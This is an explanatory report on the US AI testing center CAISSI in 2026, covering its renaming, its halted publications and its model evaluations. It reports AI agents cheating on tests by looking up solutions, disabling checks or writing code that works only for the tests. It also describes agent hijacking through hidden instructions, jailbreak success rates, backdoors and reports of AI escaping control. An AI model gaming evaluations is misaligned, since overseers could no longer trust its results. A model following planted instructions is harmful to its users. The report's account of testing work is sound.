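# CAISSI, the US Government's AI Testing Center, in 2026: The Halt in Publication and the Missing Director

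## What the center is and what was reported in November 2026

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small unit of the US Commerce Department. It tests advanced AI models, chiefly for dangers to national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards for them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

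On 8 November 2026, Garance Burke of the Associated Press (AP) reported that the center lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. She also reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), covered events from the previous seven months. The evidence is much stronger for some of its claims than for others.

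### What the AP's claims rest on

The center's lack of a permanent head is public record. One director lost the job within days in April, and his successor resigned in July. Since then, NIST director Arvind Raman has also served as the center's acting director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported this arrangement at the time.

Outsiders can also see that the center stopped publishing, but the cause is less clear. Burke writes that Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, had already reported in June that administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

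The AP's claim that the center "stopped publishing its research" is a little too broad. The center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, so at least one model evaluation became public in or after the month of the halt. By early December, NIST's news list also carried new guidance under the name CAISSI, including a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system's help. The AP's claim is more accurate for the center's regular reports on particular models than for its work on methods.

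For the claim about the White House, Burke relies on two former government officials who knew of what the story calls "ongoing" conversations. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Their account does not include the office involved or the terms of the arrangement, and "ongoing" suggests that the matter was still unsettled in early November. An earlier report offers some support for the claim. Four weeks before, the news site The Information, citing a White House official, had reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. That plan differs from informal reporting, but it would also bring the center closer to the White House, and the information came from a different kind of source. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center. It instead sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence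 Force, a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and American leadership in AI.

The rest of the story is opinion. According to Burke, some critics worry that the administration might be politicizing decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that someone could alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry. Burke quotes one critic by name, Caroline Siegel Singh, a program manager for AI at the Federation of American Scientists. Siegel Singh hopes that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" will make policy, which is not an allegation that anyone has tampered with a result. Others, unnamed, think the new arrangement's closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

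### A testing unit without regulatory powers

NIST calibrates instruments, sells reference materials, keeps official time and maintains a national database of software vulnerabilities. It is not a regulator, and companies follow most of its guidance because they find it useful. The center works the same way. The AP story calls the center an "independent division" of the Commerce Department but also refers to NIST as its parent institute, so "independent" probably doesn't mean much here.

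Burke compares the center's work with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. The center routinely does only the first of these, testing. The duties listed on its page include no power to license a model, block its release or fine its developer, and the government decides whether the public sees the test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has not written the center's duties into law.

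On paper, those duties are broad. NIST describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It is supposed to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors and other hidden behavior in foreign systems, and coordinates testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Finally, it is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same small unit therefore tests American companies' products and defends those companies abroad, and it had both roles well before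 anyone proposed bringing it closer to the White House.

Most writing about the center refers to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models that were at the frontier in 2024 no longer are, so testers who want to keep up have to start again with each new generation.

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it. The developer gives outside testers early access, and they report what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The developer can then add safeguards or postpone the launch. The center can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It doesn't need permission to test open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, but it can test them this way only after they are released.

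The center therefore gets its early access by agreement. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it announced such agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under renegotiated terms. Axios saw the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had previously prioritized rapid innovation. The administration has still relied on voluntary measures. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. When the AP story was published, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

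### Three names in three years

The Biden administration originally named the center the US AI Safety Institute, reflecting its purpose. When the Commerce Department announced the institute's leaders, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described its work as developing guidelines for safety and security, engaging with civil society and business, and cooperating closely with allies. Companies took part voluntarily then too, agreeing to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

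In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This is an odd description of the old institute, whose standards were not binding, but the new direction is clear. The center was now to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. "Safety" disappeared from the name, and national security, technical standards and competition with foreign developers moved to the front of the mission. The testing continued, and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place.

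The third name has less to do with the center. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". He had tried out the term at the UN General Assembly shortly before. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), he then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

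The order applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. *AI by any other name?*, by the lawyer Jennifer Dickey, explains that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts, and that the legal definition is unchanged because the order borrows the one Congress had already adopted for AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, including a program that recommends films. In the industry, however, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The center is the same unit, responsible for the same systems as before, but its present name could easily lead readers to conclude that the government has opened an office for superhuman machines.

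The law may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" and possible amendments to the statutes that refer to AI. That period ended on 28 November.

The exact date of the center's renaming is harder to establish. NIST had retitled its general page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), by the afternoon of 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The center's new name was in use by 12 October at the latest, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The change therefore falls within a period of about two weeks, and its most likely basis is the general order. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports, from an internal cable, that the State Department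 took the order to cover official titles as well as ordinary prose. Someone still chose the center's wording, because simply swapping the terms would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new name instead puts innovation ahead of standards, adds the word "advancing", and has an abbreviation one letter longer than the old one.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials had mostly complied with the change, but that both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" appeared on the websites of major departments. A State Department page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the supply chain for AI, introduces it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement on "Super Intelligence" have "AI" in their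 descriptions. Some politicians outside the executive branch openly resist the new term. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old one, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new one. The center's own page also mixes the terms, with "SI systems" in its mission and "AI agent evaluations" and "CAISI" in the items below.

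### Timeline, April to December 2026

The halt in publication dates from June, five months before the AP story that presents it together with the missing director and the link to the White House. At the time, the center was still called CAISI and still had a permanent director.

- April: The center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, loses the post within days, and Chris Fall takes over.
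- April: The center evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.
- About April: Lutnick invites Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center, according to a Commerce official whom The Information cited in October.
- 5 May: The center announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- June: The Wall Street Journal reports that administration officials have told the center to pause its public reports on models.
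- 16 June: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, which the center goes on to assess.
- 20 July: The center confirms Fall's resignation, the subject of Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*; Raman becomes acting director.
- August: Congress begins to ask why the reports have stopped.
- August: The White House finalizes a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, still unpublished in September according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
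- September: Trump asks leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact.
- 29 September: Trump signs the order on "Super Intelligence".
- 12 October: Reuters, already using the name CAISSI, relays The Information's report that three of the center's officials are to move to the White House.
- 8 November: The AP publishes Burke's report.
- 28 November: Kratsios's deadline for proposing a legal definition of "super intelligence" arrives.
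- Early December: NIST's news list carries the center's draft on uplift, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.
- 6 December: Newsweek publishes Giella's survey of how agencies use the new term.

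## How the center tests an AI model

The center tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The developer gives the center access to the model, often a version with weakened safeguards. The center's staff, sometimes with experts from other agencies, run the tests and report their findings to the developer. They may continue testing the model after its public release.

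### The agreements with developers

The center signed its first two agreements, memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. They also provided for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close cooperation with its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as "non-legally binding", so a company could stop sharing its models without breaking the law.

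Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Their agreements follow the same pattern, with tests before release, assessments afterwards and some shared research. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, added that the agreements allow testing in classified environments and that the center had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The administration did not disclose the terms of any of these agreements, so outsiders can't tell what the renegotiation changed. The announcement disappeared from the center's website within days.

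In *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report from August, Gold wrote that the three new deals rounded out the list of top American AI companies. But neither announcement mentions Meta, which Gold's report names, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, as a company whose advanced models had recently hacked real systems.

### Why testers want weaker safeguards

Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters to detect misuse. If a tester asks such a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked against that wording, but not whether the model could have given correct instructions.

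Evaluators want to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, so that they know how much damage it could cause if those safeguards failed. Users regularly find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get around safeguards, and anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can retrain it to stop refusing. According to NIST's May announcement, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for these evaluations.

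A thorough examination also tests the model with its safeguards switched on, to measure how hard they are to get past. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how much access this can involve. From May 2025, UK AISI tried to break the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy guidance, and "helpful-only" versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations, and switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week until August, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities.

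The comparison shows how many kinds of access a developer can grant or withhold. It doesn't show that OpenAI refused the American center anything, because the center was doing a different job for the company at the time, looking for security flaws in a product. Two evaluations of the same model may differ greatly in depth, even if an official count lists each as one evaluation.

### Other agencies and classified settings

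The center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which NIST describes as a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on the evaluations. Evaluators from elsewhere in the government may also take part in the tests.

The center needs outside specialists because it can't judge every answer alone. If a model writes code to break into a computer, a software engineer can run it to see whether it works, but nobody can check advice about a pathogen or a toxic chemical so easily. An evaluator has to know which steps usually defeat a would-be weapon maker and whether the model's answer would help with them, and some of this knowledge is secret. Even the questions can be sensitive, since a good one may reveal which part of making a weapon the government considers difficult. In a classified setting, specialists can write such questions and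 compare the answers with facts they couldn't put into an ordinary test.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that another example is whether AI models "know and might leak classified information". A company can hardly test for this itself, because its staff would need to know the secrets to recognize them.

Secrecy can also make a model harder to fix, because its developer's engineers, who are best placed to fix it, may not have clearance to see the test it failed. Gold reports a related disagreement inside the administration. Some officials want to route testing through the National Security Agency (NSA), which already works with the center, while others object that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. Executive Order 14409 has since given the NSA and other agencies their own secret process for testing cyber capabilities.

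### What the center looks for

The center mainly tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Evaluators assess how well a model can hack and whether it could help someone make or use a biological or chemical weapon. According to OpenAI, by September 2025 the center had been evaluating its models in these areas for more than a year.

The center added another area that July, when it began working with OpenAI on the security of agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, for example by browsing websites and filling in forms. Even if the user means no harm, an outsider could take control of the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads.

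The center can run foreign open-weight models on its own computers and remove their safeguards itself, so in this respect it can examine a Chinese model more freely than an unreleased American one.

The center also looks for backdoors and other hidden behavior in foreign systems. A model with a backdoor acts normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does something its creator planned, such as writing insecure code. Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors because testers who don't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without setting it off. Finding no backdoor therefore falls well short of proving that the model has none.

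### An example from chemistry

On 28 October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with the center. A benchmark is a standardized test that evaluators can give to many models and score in the same way. The government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains how DualChem works. It was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale AI and the center had announced in February 2025. The partnership uses a type of contract that lets the government and private companies do research together.

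DualChem has 600 questions on topics that include designing molecules and making them. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Its questions are realistic and ambiguous, because the same knowledge could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas older benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesize a protein, a process that could produce a useful material or a harmful one.

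Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test and checked whether they got the chemistry right. It also compared the models' and experts' judgments of how serious each question's potential for misuse was, and checked whether a model answered a question after recognizing that the answer could be misused.

The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgments of severity often differed considerably from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognized a possible misuse, which Sehwag found the most surprising result. Scale also found that models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what researchers would expect.

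If we treat the 600 questions as a random sample of the subject, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. The gap between a typical model and the best ones is far larger, so it is probably real, but a two-point difference between two models would mean very little.

It is harder to judge a model's danger from its accuracy. Scale wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better novices do with a model than without it. If novices could complete 20% of a task with a search engine and 35% with a search engine and a model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. The results FedScoop reports are scores for models, not for people. A model that scored 67% might add little if its correct answers were all in textbooks, while a weaker model might add a lot if it could explain the one step where novices usually fail. Written answers also can't show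 whether someone could obtain the ingredients and carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

NIST acknowledges that claims about what AI systems can do often don't match what a benchmark measured. It gives the example of a claim about "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark may have measured only accuracy at answering math problems. Measurement specialists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures.

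A low score can also mislead. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may instead have refused to answer, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or it might have done better with a search engine and other tools. Evaluators can usually be more confident that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

DualChem's questions are not public, for good reason. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely. A model that saw the questions during training may score well without having the general ability. But if the questions stay private, outside scientists can't check whether they are any good and have to trust Scale and the center.

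The center has tried to make these methods more consistent by drafting a guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". By then, the center had been testing models under agreements with developers for about a year and a half.

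### What happens to the findings

The center shares its findings with the developer first. The best-documented case is its work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software on a user's behalf. In July 2025 the center received early access, which helped it understand how the system was built. It then "red-teamed" the released version, deliberately attacking it to find weak points.

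According to OpenAI, the team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. At first they looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but the team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The center used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. It reported them immediately to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

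This work improved a widely used product and required specialists in both conventional cybersecurity and AI. But OpenAI's account suggests that the team found the flaws after the product was released. Early access made the later work easier but did not keep the flaws from reaching the public. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can be more valuable than single evaluations before a launch.

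Most of the public information about this case comes from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws. The center published a short notice two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). In it, the center confirmed that it had worked with UK AISI to identify security issues in both companies' systems, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. OpenAI had good reason to write about a problem it fixed in a day. Readers can't tell from such posts whether there were other findings that a company handled less well.

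### More than 40 evaluations

According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. If the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two a month, which is a lot for a staff of roughly 30.

The sentence before the figure in the announcement covers tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so the figure can't be taken as the number of models that the government checked before launch. Several of the 40 evaluations may also have concerned the same model. NIST did not say how many of the results it had made public. Some of the work concerned models that only the companies and the government could use, and the center probably published little about those.

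### The limits of voluntary testing

Since the center cannot demand access or block a release, each developer decides how much of this procedure the center can carry out. The developer can choose which model to hand over, how early, and with which safeguards removed. If the center gets a model only days before launch, it can run quick automated tests but may not have time for the slower work by experts. If the developer changes the model afterwards, the results may no longer apply to the version people use.

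Companies that cooperate get free help from specialists, some of whom can draw on secret information, and can tell customers that the government tested their product. These incentives are weakest when a company expects a bad result shortly before an important launch, which is also when testing matters most.

The government as a whole has stronger powers than the center. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two of its models, Mythos and Fable. The center is part of that department but did not make the decision. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline. The magazine also noted that neither the federal government nor the companies are legally required to listen to the center.

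### Testing since June 2026

In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its reports on models, but the testing apparently went on. Two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had since its creation. The sources are anonymous and their statement is general, but nothing in the later reporting contradicts it, and the center's assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with it.

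Transformer also noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American center. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model even so. It may have found nothing new, or the companies may have left out its findings.

In August Gold reported that the White House had told the center to stop communicating with the public and that even meetings with other agencies were "off limits". If this included the TRAINS Taskforce, the center lost its regular way of getting advice on its tests from experts elsewhere in the government, at least for a while. Gold's sources did not say that the tests themselves had stopped.

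The more recent evidence concerns methods. DualChem came out at the end of October, but Scale published it, and much of the work must have been done earlier. Fenkell said the company was having great discussions with the center but could not share details of any other projects with it. Scale sells evaluation services and hopes to build more tests for the government, so it has an interest in sounding positive. The center's draft on uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), followed on 24 November, about two weeks after the AP report. The center clearly still has people working on how to test models. But neither publication involves an unreleased model, and the most direct evidence about work on those models is still what Transformer's two sources said in July.

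## What the center published before the halt

Between 2024 and June 2026, the center published evaluations of named AI models, joint tests with UK AISI, research on testing methods, and guidelines for developers and evaluators. The evaluations of Chinese models attracted the most attention, but the guidelines and methods papers outnumber them on NIST's list of the center's work.

### Guidelines and testing methods

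The center published its first draft guidelines in 2024, advising developers on how to evaluate and reduce the risk that people misuse their models. A second draft followed in January 2025. In early 2026, the center published a series of documents, beginning with NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators analyze their results with an explicit statistical model. According to NIST, such a model can estimate how hard each question is and give a better idea of the uncertainty in a score. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after their release.

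The center also worked with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST (2026) presented in slides in April. The initiative is meant to let agents act securely for their users and work with other systems.

The research on methods included findings about American models. In early 2025 the center tested how easily an attacker could hijack agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office, travel, chat and banking settings. According to NIST, the center chose that model because earlier tests had ranked it among the most resistant.

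Later that year the center looked for cheating in its past test records. It built a tool that uses a language model to search for cases where an agent had solved a task in a way the testers didn't intend, and staff checked each success by hand. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to hacking puzzles online three times, and that the company's older o3 did so once. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five of 498 software repair tasks by disabling checks or writing code that worked only for the tests. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. The center had let agents use the internet in some of these tests so that they could install software, and it planned to tighten its procedures.

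In early 2026 the center helped analyze a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded against every model at least once. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and that more capable models were not reliably more secure. Attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. The post does not give results for each model, so it would have been little help to a company choosing between them.

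### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, the center published its best-known report, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and others were private tests the center had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

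The table shows the percentage of tasks that the main models solved on eight benchmarks. The figures come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which was published that December and added a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 66 | 67 | 42 | 37 | 51 |
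| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 74 | 47 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63 | 67 | 43 | 55 | 56 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90 | 90 | 86 | 89 | 89 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 88 | 84 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 87 | 79 | 71 | 79 | 84 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 82 | 82 | 86 | 93 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 67 | 73 | 78 | 84 |

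Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That fairly describes the hacking results, where the best American model was about 30 points ahead of V3.1, but it fits the rest of the table less well. V3.1 was within about a point of the leaders in general knowledge and beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the group, on six of the eight benchmarks.

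GPT-5's cheating on hacking puzzles could explain only a small part of its lead on Cybench. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so even if all three cases of cheating had counted toward the published score, they would account for at most 7.5 points of a lead of more than 33.

The center measured the cost of completing the work, since a model with cheap tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) can be expensive if it needs many attempts. GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

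The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions instead of their user's. For one kind of hijacking, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the older R1 tried to carry out the attacker's task in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

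The center also asked the models politically sensitive questions, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones in one dataset, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

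The center reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the growth started from a low base.

### Objections to the DeepSeek report

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accused NIST of passing off industrial policy as security research. Hartford develops AI models without built-in refusals and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the objections are reasonable.

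Hartford's main complaint is that NIST blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own service and its downloadable weights. The app sends users' data to servers in China, while a downloaded model can run without sending data anywhere. As Hartford points out, the report contained no evidence of backdoors or stolen data. But the center ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, so its security findings apply to downloaded models too. For example, an agent running a downloaded model on a company's own server can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

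Hartford also wanted the comparison to include more open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. With gpt-oss as the only American open model, it was hard to tell whether DeepSeek was unusually careless or whether open models generally had weaker safeguards. The center's tests in July 2026 had a related problem, because they ran American closed models with their developers' extra filters on and Chinese open models without any. Anyone who downloads an open model gets it without those filters, so the comparison is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't separate the effect of the filters from differences between the models themselves.

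Hartford objects to the private benchmarks as well, because outsiders can't check them. They involve the same trade-off as DualChem's unpublished questions.

The political purpose is clearer. NIST presented the evaluation as a response to the president's AI Action Plan, which directs the center to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The political questions tested only for Chinese state narratives, and Hartford notes that nobody looked for American bias in the American models.

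Supporters liked the report for much the same reason. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped it would win votes for banning DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said it confirmed that Chinese models were easier to subvert and more likely to push the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. Senator Budd (2026) argued in a June letter to the White House that such research helps developers avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

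The political purpose explains why the center chose DeepSeek and why Lutnick was so triumphant, but it isn't a reason to reject the measurements. The center also later published results less convenient for American companies.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November 2025. The report, dated 12 December, covered eight benchmarks in four areas. The center called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi scored highest of the seven models compared on one mathematics test, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but was well behind the best American models in hacking.

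Kimi's censorship depended on the language of the question. NIST reports that Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, about 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures cannot be compared with the September figures for DeepSeek because the center had expanded its set of questions. Few people were using Kimi. In its first month, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period.

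The last evaluation before the halt was of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center tested it in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). It used nine benchmarks in five areas:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
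| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

To turn these percentages into one number, the center used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

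p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that took somewhat different tests. On the center's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

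The center concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It also found that V4 Pro was good value. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These results largely reversed the center's September finding that DeepSeek cost more than a comparable American model.

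In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out that three benchmarks account for most of V4 Pro's deficit, and that each has a weakness. The center ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and the center scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. These tests also carried more weight because each of the five areas counted equally, however many benchmarks it contained. If the center applied those weights to the nine tests in the table, the three disputed ones made up half of V4 Pro's overall score.

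Brand and Lambert also objected to the simple software the center used to run its agents. Developers train models to use more elaborate coding tools, and a model may do much better with those tools. This criticism applies to American models too, so the effect on the gap between the two countries is unclear. The newsletter's two writers disagree about how far behind open models are.

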